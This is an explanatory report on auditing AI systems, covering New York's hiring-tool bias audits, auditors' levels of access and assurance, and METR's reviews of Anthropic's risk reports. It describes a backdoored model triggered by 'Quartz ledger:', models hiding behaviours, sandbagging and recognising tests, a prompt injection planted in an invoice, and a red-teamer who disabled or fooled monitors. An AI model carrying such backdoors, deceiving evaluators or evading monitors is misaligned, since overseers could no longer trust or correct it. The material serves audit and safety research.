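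Group C has the lowest ratio in the table, but 10 applicants are too few to support a conclusion. If the tool gave everyone in C the same 20% chance of selection as applicants in A, it would still select at most one of them about 38% of the time. If it gave them half that chance, it would still select two or more about 26% of the time, and C would appear to do at least as well as A. One more selection would raise C's ratio from 0.50 to 1.00. With two more instead of one, C would have the highest selection rate, 30%, and B's ratio would fall from 0.70 to 0.47 even though B's selection rate had not changed.

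DCWP's rule lets the auditor leave C out of the ratios because it makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the auditor's reason, the number of applicants in C and their selection rate. But a percentage is a poor way to decide whether a group is too small. One of DCWP's examples has only 168 applicants, so two groups with four people each are above 2% and get a ratio. In a pool of a million applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 19,000, even though its ratio would be quite precise.

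DCWP's other worked example shows why recalculation is worthwhile. Its table of racial and ethnic groups lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204. The table that splits the same groups by sex lists 205 Hispanic men, with 90 selected, and 190 Hispanic women, with 82 selected. The second table therefore totals 395 Hispanic applicants and 172 selections. Thirteen extra applicants can't account for 32 extra selections, so at least one table is wrong. The Hispanic impact ratio is 0.97 using the first table and about 0.84 using the second. The applicants are fictional, but an auditor who found the same discrepancy in a real log would have to resolve it before signing.

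### What the ratio leaves out

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so the hotel company can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool. The 0.8 threshold comes from the "four-fifths rule" in federal employment practice. Under that rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's is a reason to investigate for disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. Wright and colleagues call it a rule of thumb, and a ratio on either side of 0.8 doesn't prove or disprove discrimination. Other discrimination laws still apply to the hotel company, though, and a rejected applicant could use the published figure in a lawsuit.

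A ratio of 1.00 would leave a good deal unknown as well, because the calculation omits:

- Validity, or whether the scores measure anything that the job requires. A tool that chose people by lottery would get a ratio close to 1.00 with enough applicants. For Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, a former chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), this is the question that civil rights law poses about any screening device. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes a similar test in New York, where employers may be liable for a discriminatory impact unless they can show that the tool is job related.
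- Disability. A timed online game could screen out applicants who have difficulty using a mouse, and the required ratios would not reveal it.
- Age. Wright and colleagues describe the first case of algorithmic hiring bias that the EEOC settled, in 2023, in which software automatically rejected older applicants. The ratios that Local Law 144 requires would have missed it.
- The employer's actual use of the scores. For tools that give scores, the law compares the share of each group above the median. Suppose half of A and half of B score above the median, for a ratio of 1.00, but the hotel company interviews only the top 70 people, of whom 66 are from A and 4 from B. Its interview rates are then 6.6% and 1%, and the ratio for interviews is 0.15.

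Lam and colleagues try to fill some of these gaps by adding criteria on governance and risk assessment to the calculation. The company must show that it has identified and evaluated the risks of bias, which gives the auditor a chance to notice that the company interviews only the top few candidates. But these additions reflect BABL AI's view of what a rigorous audit needs, and an employer can still comply with the law by buying the calculation alone.

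### Settling disputes

Companies usually dislike being told that their hiring software selects one group at 70% of another's rate. Lam and colleagues would let the audited company read the report before publication, but only to point out factual errors or omissions that might have materially affected it.

Suppose the hotel company replies that 50 of the 400 applications from B were duplicates, sent by people the tool had already rejected. If so, B's selection rate is 56 out of 350, or 16%, and the ratio rises to 0.80. The auditor confirms the duplicates, then checks A and finds that 125 of its 1,000 applications were also duplicates. Without them, A's rate is 200 out of 875, or 22.9%, and the ratio is 0.70 again. The company's correction was accurate, but the company had no reason to look for errors that worked in its favor.

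Other disputes are about judgement, as when the company argues that the auditor should have compared hires instead of interviews. Because such disputes can arise, the scope has to be in writing before anyone sees the results. The auditor can print the company's objection next to the finding, but shouldn't change the measure because the company dislikes the number. If the company withholds the log, the auditor has to qualify the conclusion or withdraw.

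Some disagreements about the law never get resolved. Wright and colleagues found an employer that had published a bias audit after a long disclaimer saying that, in the employer's opinion, the law did not cover its tool.

### Writing the report

DCWP's rule requires employers to publish a summary with the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each category. The summary must also include the number of people whose category is unknown and the date the employer began using the tool. The rule doesn't require a signed opinion on whether the figures are right.

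Lam and colleagues want the report to give the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. It should also explain what the audit left out and how much assurance it gives. A certificate would then show whether the system passed or failed. For Local Law 144, such a certificate could mislead, as a clean report on a weak framework can, because Lam and colleagues' criterion on impact ratios only requires the company to disclose them, so the hotel company's tool could pass with a ratio of 0.70.

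A short conclusion in words would be safer:

> In our opinion, the impact ratios for version 3 of the tool over the past 12 months contain no material error. Group B's ratio was 0.70, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. We did not examine age, disability or whether the scores predict how well people do the job.

### How the law has worked

Wright and colleagues made an early attempt to measure compliance. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask about any documents they had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices in total, and only 11 employers had published both.

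The other 373 employers hadn't necessarily broken the law by not posting an audit. Some may not have used a hiring tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Some may have been waiting for an auditor or have put the report where the students couldn't find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether there should have been one. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City.

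The published results looked very good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, though employers had also left out 20% of the ratios because the groups were small. But in interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, if not most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which they put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost much more, so employers with bad results had a financial reason to keep them private. Selective publication is probably the main reason the ratios looked so good, although the researchers could not prove it and their sample leaned towards employers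 that hire Cornell graduates.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published the examination of DCWP that included the test calls. It covered July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. Nobody has confirmed all 17 as violations, and one company could account for several. The sample included only companies that had published audits, so it doesn't show how many others should have published one.

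DCWP had a formal workbook for enforcing the law and could ask the city's technology office for help, but DLA Piper reports that it used neither when it decided whether companies had broken the rules. Six months earlier, DCWP's commissioner had told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said that it had received few complaints and would continue with an "education-first" approach.

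DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it never received most of the test complaints, so it would have seen little evidence either way. DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, closer review of bias audits and more use of the technology office. However, Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP had this power and rarely used it.

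Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became DCWP's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP now has more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its early priorities. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, an October 2026 report on a City Council hearing, says Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. These changes make DCWP more likely to look for violations itself, which it refused to promise in 2025.

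The bias audit has changed little. In August 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described an annual audit, a published summary and a notice to candidates. The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) only orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees. A May 2026 bill, described by the news site Hoodline (2026), would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP with an online complaint portal. The portal would help people who know a tool has rejected them, but it would do little about employers that decide for themselves that the law doesn't apply. Connecticut's legislators drew on New York's law for their own rules on hiring tools, which take effect in October 2027. Cunningham and Witt report that the legislators kept the notices but left out the bias audit.

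## What auditors are allowed to see

The hotel company's auditor could find a gap between groups in a log of decisions, without seeing the software. Some faults never appear in such a log because they occur only on inputs that almost nobody types. Whether an auditor can find them depends largely on how much access the developer is willing to give.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small language model trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some of the training examples, however, the question begins with "Quartz ledger:" and the model learns to agree with the user. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the trained model answers Lima, but it answers Quito when the same question begins with "Quartz ledger:". Researchers call this a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger. A similar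 backdoor could make a bank's loan model approve any application that contained the trigger phrase.

### Four kinds of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box access.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the system and read its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats this as the minimum for an informative audit, because the results show how the system behaves and the developer has to disclose little. As with red-teaming, finding no fault is only weak evidence that there is none. If a fault affects one input in 100,000, an auditor who tries 10,000 random inputs has a 90% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor would need about 300,000 inputs.

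The trigger is far rarer than that. The model processes "Quartz ledger:" as four tokens (pieces of text) from a vocabulary of 49,152, which allows almost six quintillion four-token sequences. Finding a similar phrase may not help either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method found similar phrases, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor.

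Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, such as the score it gives to each possible next word. If the score for "Quito" rose slightly whenever a question contained "ledger", the auditor would have reason to investigate that word, even though the model still answered "Lima". Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model might write that the phrase means it should agree. But the auditor would first have to put the phrase in a question, and Casper and colleagues warn that models' explanations often don't match how they reached a decision. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts written reasoning as black-box access. Because the labels vary, an audit report should list what the auditor received and not just name a category.

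White-box access lets the auditor see everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and fine-tune it (train it further). Khilar looked for the trigger in the weights without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted earlier version and ranks tokens by how strongly the difference acts on them. The raw ranking is nearly useless, because any two harmless fine-tunes of the same model produce similar rankings. Khilar compared the suspect with several harmless fine-tunes to find the token that stood out only in the suspect, and "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens.

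The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar tested on two small models. It failed on all eight models that Khilar had trained to evade it, and their backdoors worked as well as before. Cryptographers have also proved that someone who constructs a model's weights directly can plant backdoors that no efficient method will detect, even with access to every weight. Fine-tuning would be little help in finding a secret phrase, but it is better for finding abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed, such as knowledge of how to make a weapon.

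Outside-the-box access means access to documents, source code, training data, logs, internal test results and staff. The "Quartz ledger:" examples would be in the training data, and an auditor could find them by looking for phrases that accompany wrong answers. But if an attacker had altered the weights after training, the data would not contain them. Brundage and colleagues list about 40 things that an auditor might ask for, from board minutes to casual conversations with employees. Conversations can be useful because an engineer may mention something that no document records, such as a batch of data from an unfamiliar contractor.

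### The argument for deeper access

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a system is not enough for a rigorous audit. Their argument has six premises.

1. An auditor cannot try every input. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that a fault is absent.
2. The results depend on the auditor's choice of questions. A developer who knows the questions can also correct those particular answers and leave the underlying flaw in place.
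3. Queries don't separate the parts of a system. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request. A thief who stole the model could run it without the filter.
4. Access to the inside allows stronger tests. An auditor can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, where an outsider has to guess. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who had worked them out on an open model and then tried them on the closed ones.
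5. Documents and data help auditors trace a fault to its cause and decide what to test. If the people who rated a model's training answers all came from one country, the auditor knows which biases to look for.
6. Developers can give this access with little more risk of leaks than they already accept from their own employees.

They conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, and that closer scrutiny requires deeper access. The first two premises are hard to dispute. The fourth shows that better tests are possible, but not that auditors will get better results from them.

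*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models, each trained to have a hidden habit, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI agent tried to identify the habit with different tools. Using ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied texts for the audited model to continue. None of the tools that looked inside the model did as well, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3%. The agent sometimes barely used a tool or couldn't tell a real clue from noise.

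These results weaken the case for demanding white-box access in every audit. But many of the habits could be found through conversation with the right prompts, which would not uncover a four-token trigger. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and human specialists might have learned more from the models' internals. An auditor who has only a week and no such specialists should probably spend that time improving the questions they ask the model.

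### Developers' objections

Developers are willing to have outsiders test their models but want to limit what the testers receive. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, recommends giving assessors only the information necessary and protecting training data and weights. It also recommends that assessors show they can handle sensitive material before they receive any.

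Theft is the most serious concern, because whoever stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues point out that even without the weights, outsiders can work out parts of a model's design from the scores it gives to words. But Casper and colleagues think a developer could share a small subset of the weights with little danger. A developer therefore has to consider what someone could reconstruct from each item an auditor requests.

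One option is remote access, where auditors send their tests to the developer's servers and get back the results but never the weights. They could first write and debug the tests on a mock model. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet designed an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure. Another option is to work on site, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear facilities. An AI auditor could work in a secure room on a computer that the developer monitors. But the developer could then see what the auditor was testing, which Brundage and colleagues say a secure environment should prevent.

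An auditor with several clients could also carry trade secrets from one to another. The usual protection is a confidentiality agreement, backed by liability for breaches and professional penalties. Casper and colleagues add that developers regularly recruit each other's researchers, so their own employees may be the greater risk. That argument is stronger for know-how than for model weights, because each person given access to the weights is another person a spy could bribe. Confidentiality terms can also silence an auditor, so the contract should keep the model's design secret but let the auditor publish the audit's conclusion.

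Charnock and colleagues propose matching auditors' access to the risk of a release. A minor update might need only queries and basic information, a significant jump in ability would need grey-box access, and the biggest advances white-box access and comprehensive documents. Accounts that expire automatically would limit what auditors could take away. But someone has to decide how risky a release is before the audit begins, and a developer that calls its update minor gets the lightest inspection.

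Deeper access also takes staff time and may delay a release. A dedicated contact person and standard terms would save some of that time. For now, evaluators often get very little time to do their work. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

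### Secret questions for a secret model

Auditors also need to protect their private test questions, because sending them to a developer's servers carries the same risk as OpenAI's access to FrontierMath. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that kept the developer's model secret from the evaluators and their questions secret from the developer. It used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read.

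The process has four main steps:

1. One party rents a machine with an enclave. Its chip contains secret numbers from the factory and uses them to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it is running.
2. Both parties check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted model and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions. Either may hide parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
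4. Both parties approve the code. The enclave then runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute AISI used GPT-2, a long-outdated model, and five rows of test data. The new pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model. AVERI, a research institute that promotes frontier auditing, tested it with questions that no model had ever processed, on dangers such as chemical weapons and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of questions on harmful content in the Singaporean context.

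Trask and colleagues, who all work for organisations that took part, acknowledge the pilot's weaknesses. Google found it too difficult to remove all its proprietary functions from the code, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything. Google's own services also signed and checked the report on what software was running, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The model was small enough for one chip, while the largest models will need many. In this pilot, the enclave protected the questions but did not give AVERI a deeper view of the model, so it would not have made "Quartz ledger:" any easier to find.

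### Whether the evidence is sound

An auditor with full access can still see a false or incomplete record. The weakest evidence is usually the auditee's own statement. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once told METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The full test records would have been stronger evidence, because METR could have checked them for mistakes. Rerunning the tests would have been better still.

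Someone may also alter a record after the event. Suppose a bank's AI agent logs every payment it approves. A program can calculate a fingerprint of each entry, a short code that changes if anyone edits a single character, and combine the fingerprints into one. Each night the bank sends the combined fingerprint to an outside witness. If a manager deletes an entry a week later, the recalculated fingerprint won't match the witness's copy. Engineers call this a tamper-evident log. It can't detect an entry that was false from the start, though an enclave can help by certifying which program wrote it.

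A genuine record may still be incomplete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a company that takes fingerprints of material at 3,413 public addresses. For 74 of them, the company's software stopped reading at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes, so the fingerprints were correct but probably covered only the beginning of each file. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the reading finished, what it covers and what it leaves out.

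The auditor should also choose the sample, because an auditee that picks the log entries itself can leave out the ones that contain errors. Undisclosed logs are harder to detect, since an auditor can't sample a log without knowing it exists. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing a developer's total computing use with the models it has disclosed, since a large unexplained amount could indicate a hidden model. They also say that if a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion.

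Finally, the deployed version may differ from the audited one. A developer can keep the same model but change its standing instructions, its filters or the tools it can use, and any of these changes may alter the risk. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a model in an enclave and publishes which versions of the model, software and instructions it has approved. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that auditors also run their tests in an enclave and publish signed results, so that users can check that they are dealing with the model that passed. A model with a backdoor could still pass if the tests never included the trigger.

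### Grading an audit of AI agents

Companies have begun to use AI agents to audit other AI agents. The two may run on the same model and have the same weaknesses, a problem that ordinary rules on independence don't cover. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading each audit from 0 to 3 on who carries it out, what technology it uses (the "substrate") and what evidence it relies on.

| Grade | Who audits | Technology | Evidence |
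| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The agent itself or its operators | Same model family, tools, safeguards and hosting as the auditee | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different model version, but some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate firm that the auditee pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed, tamper-evident logs with an outside witness |
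| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays | No shared AI components, with fixed-rule checks that others can rerun | Records produced in an enclave or with equivalent proof |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's auditor who used the auditee's model and relied on the agent's own account would get 0. If either side won't disclose its technology, the overall grade can't be higher than 1.

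The protocol has seven steps. The auditor lists the agents and what they can do, maps who controls and pays whom, compares the technology on both sides, and collects and grades the evidence. The auditor then tests the agent's behaviour, a named person decides on the opinion, and the published report includes all three grades. An AI system may gather evidence but may not issue the opinion.

For example, a company might use an agent to compare its purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts and flag any that don't match. A supplier hides an instruction in an invoice note that makes the agent ignore an overcharge. The company's internal audit team checks the agent's work with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's logs. The grades are 1, 0 and 1, so the overall grade is 0.

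To estimate what such an audit would catch, Ghanem and Al-Bander consider 100 frauds that the first agent has missed. They assume that 90 exploit a weakness the two agents share, so the second agent misses those too. It catches almost all of the other ten. They also assume that an internal team reports only 60% of what it finds, so about six of the 100 are reported. If a staff member had deleted a warning from the log, the audit would find nothing.

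Now suppose an outside firm does the work with another vendor's model, a fixed-rule program and records from an enclave. The grades are 2, 3 and 3, so the overall grade is 2. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that only five of the 100 missed frauds exploit a shared weakness. The firm catches about 86 and reports 77, assuming it reports 90% of what it finds. It would also detect the deleted warning, because the fingerprints would no longer match.

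These numbers come from assumptions, and nobody has measured them on real audits. With other plausible values, the internal team would report between two and 16 of the frauds. Some evidence suggests that AI systems share weaknesses. In one study, nine AI judges from seven model families gave only about as much information as two independent judges would, though they were rating text, not auditing. If the result carries over to audits, switching to another vendor's model would help less than it seems to, and the fixed-rule checks would matter more.

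The overall grade can also mislead. An internal team with different technology and enclave records would score 1, 3 and 3, for an overall grade of 1. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, it would report 52% of the kind of fault it was worst at finding. An audit with 2 on all three scales would report only 46%, despite its higher overall grade. A company choosing between the two should look at the grades on all three scales.

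## How much confidence an audit of a frontier developer gives

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit by who carries it out and what they rely on. Financial auditors instead state how confident they are in their conclusion, by giving either limited or reasonable assurance.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

To give reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. The auditor then gives the conclusion as a positive statement, for instance that the accounts are right in all material respects. The auditor of a furniture wholesaler might match a random sample of sales to signed delivery notes, write to customers to confirm what they owe, and test whether the finance department's controls worked all year.

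Limited assurance takes less work than reasonable assurance and leaves a higher risk that the auditor will miss a material error. The auditor might ask the finance director why sales rose 12%, compare the figures with last year's, and look deeper only if something seems wrong. The auditor then words the conclusion negatively, stating that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong. Neither level corresponds to a fixed percentage of confidence, and even reasonable assurance is no guarantee, since a clever fraud can fool a competent auditor.

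Both levels depend on features of accounts that a general-purpose AI model lacks. The wholesaler's sales for the year form a finite list. If an auditor finds no errors in a random sample of 60 out of 10,000 sales, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 10,000 are wrong. Nobody can list what people will type into a chatbot next year. An auditor could sample last year's conversations, but would learn little from them about new uses or about attackers, who look for inputs that everyone else missed.

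Errors in accounts can also be measured in money, so an auditor can decide that mistakes totalling less than £50,000 would not change anyone's decision, and tolerate them. Counting a chatbot's errors doesn't show how serious they are, because one workable recipe for a pathogen could matter more than a million wrong answers about football.

Finally, a model, unlike an invoice, may behave differently when an auditor examines it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. This weakens reassuring results much more than alarming ones. If a model breaks into a network during a test, it is able to do so, whether or not it recognised the test. If it behaves well, the auditor can defend writing "the model did not try to evade oversight in our 4,000 test tasks, and we cannot exclude that it recognised them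 as tests", but should not write "the model does not try to evade oversight".

The accountants' terms for levels of assurance still suit parts of a frontier audit. A developer's list of releases in 2026 is short, so an auditor could give reasonable assurance that a named manager approved every one. The same report might give only limited assurance about how the models behave, as long as it kept the two conclusions separate.

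### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show which mistakes an audit of a frontier developer can rule out. They are especially concerned about what they call abstraction errors, where the auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company. These errors can occur because of configuration drift, or because the auditor examines a well-behaved flagship product while a research model inside the company has wider permissions and weaker controls. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may also become dangerous when other software lets it use tools and work for hours. Or the company may protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly. At least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen.

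In a hypothetical example of how the levels differ, a developer makes three statements about its new model: the model can't help an amateur write a computer worm, a safety committee approved the release after seeing the test results, and the company isn't using a more capable model internally.

An AAL-1 audit ("limited assurance") lasts from a few weeks to a few months and covers one system. The auditors query several versions of the model, switch its safety filters on and off, interview a few key staff and see a small amount of internal material. They could test the first statement with their own questions about worms, though they might miss an ability that takes skilled prompting to bring out. For the other two statements, they would largely have to rely on what the company told them. They might conclude that they found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that the system can reliably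 help with new cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not call such a light engagement an audit.

AAL-2 ("moderate assurance") takes months and covers the company's practices as well as one or more systems. The auditors get grey-box access and can remove every safeguard. They also see samples of training logs, records of past incidents and the full safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. They rerun some of the company's own tests, look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by a model), and check that the model they tested is the one the public uses. They could discover from the committee's records and interviews with its members that it had approved the release before the results arrived. They could report whether the company followed its release procedure for this model. But they assume that the areas they sampled are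 typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they could not rule out a secret model.

At AAL-3 ("high assurance"), everything in the company is in scope unless the parties agree otherwise, and the lead auditor stays for several years. The auditors have white-box access to all models, can interview all relevant staff, and monitor computing use to detect undisclosed training. They could therefore check the third statement and conclude that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. That conclusion depends on the monitoring working as intended and on at least one auditor being honest and competent.

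AAL-4 ("very high assurance") is for readers who think the company may be cheating with great skill and a large budget. Brundage and colleagues borrow from arms control, and suggest that an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety might need this level. Inspectors would arrive without warning, and specialists would take apart a sample of chips to look for tampering. Several teams would check the company independently, and employees could earn a bounty for reporting hidden computing power. The auditors could conclude that the company had kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them. They could still miss an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

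| Level | Which of the three statements auditors could check | Estimated cost | Feasible, as seen in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | The first, in part | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | The first two | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | All three, if the monitoring works | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | All three, even if the company is cheating | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

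Brundage and colleagues call the costs loose estimates. The one for AAL-4 looks low for several teams, surprise inspections and dismantled chips.

An assurance level indicates how confident the auditors are in their conclusions, not how safe the company is. An AAL-4 audit could find with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor, so a company that advertises "audited to AAL-3" hasn't told its customers what the audit found.

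Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, perhaps those that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. But they also say that higher levels are appropriate when a company has strong incentives to cut corners, as a developer does when it is racing its rivals to a launch. By that reasoning, the leading developers already need AAL-3, and recommending AAL-2 makes sense mainly because nobody can yet carry out an AAL-3 audit.

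To rule out a secret model, auditors need a trustworthy account of everything the company's chips have done, which is still difficult to produce. AAL-3 also requires an oversight body that can inspect the audit itself, and funding from someone other than the company. AAL-4 would probably require governments to take part, because some of the information concerns national security.

The paper appeared in January 2026 together with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The paper's lead author, Miles Brundage, founded the institute and used to work on policy at OpenAI. Four of his co-authors are also at AVERI. AVERI's enclave trial with Google DeepMind tested a method and led to no conclusion about the company's practices, so it was not an audit of Google.

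### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's work at Anthropic shows how a real assessment compares with these levels. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July, including one it had not released. One section covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February.

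Most of the section's eight claims belong to three lines of defence: the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, they are unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways that Anthropic doesn't know about, and monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model is secretly misaligned across the board, but only "somewhat likely" that the barriers would prevent a catastrophe if one were. The section also includes a review by Anthropic's own model, Claude, and this review would get the lowest grade for shared technology on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

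On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter any conclusion.

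The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. Of the three lines of defence, limited capabilities are the most likely to weaken as Anthropic builds more capable models, so the reviewers' agreement about the July models doesn't automatically apply to the next ones.

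Jurkovic and colleagues were much more critical of the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk, and if those methods could miss it, a finding of low risk means little.

Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version. After reading them, the reviewers thought its monitoring, the third line of defence, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence for letting auditors see confidential material, since three reviewers learned something from one document that no outsider could have. But the public still can't see the examples, so it can't judge how much weaker the monitoring is.

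An accountant who believed a company's accounts were right but found the evidence inadequate would have to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. METR instead reports both its belief that the risk is low and its criticism of the evidence. A careful reader learns more this way, although the conclusion is easier to repeat than the criticism.

METR had reached a similarly mixed conclusion in May 2026 about the February report, this time on the risk that Anthropic's models could automate research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including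 its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

The October review falls below AAL-1 on the scale of Brundage and colleagues, because auditors at that level test the system themselves. It was broader than an AAL-1 audit in that it considered several models and Anthropic's internal monitoring. The veto is another weakness, even though Anthropic didn't use it. If developers can block reviews, the public sees only the ones they allow, much as New Yorkers mostly saw bias audits with good results.

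METR had tested Anthropic's monitoring directly earlier in the year. According to its June progress report (METR, 2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside the company acting as a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But nobody was monitoring the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which would have revealed the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. That conclusion seems to depend on models having to plan in writing that monitors can read, and an auditor would need to check this again for each new model. Still, the test provided far more specific evidence than a reviewer could get from a report, because it showed what would catch a misbehaving model and what would not.

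### Closer access and more redactions

Five days before the October review appeared, Anthropic announced that METR would get much closer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access as "employee-like" and says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as the company does. Six METR staff now have desks and company equipment at Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

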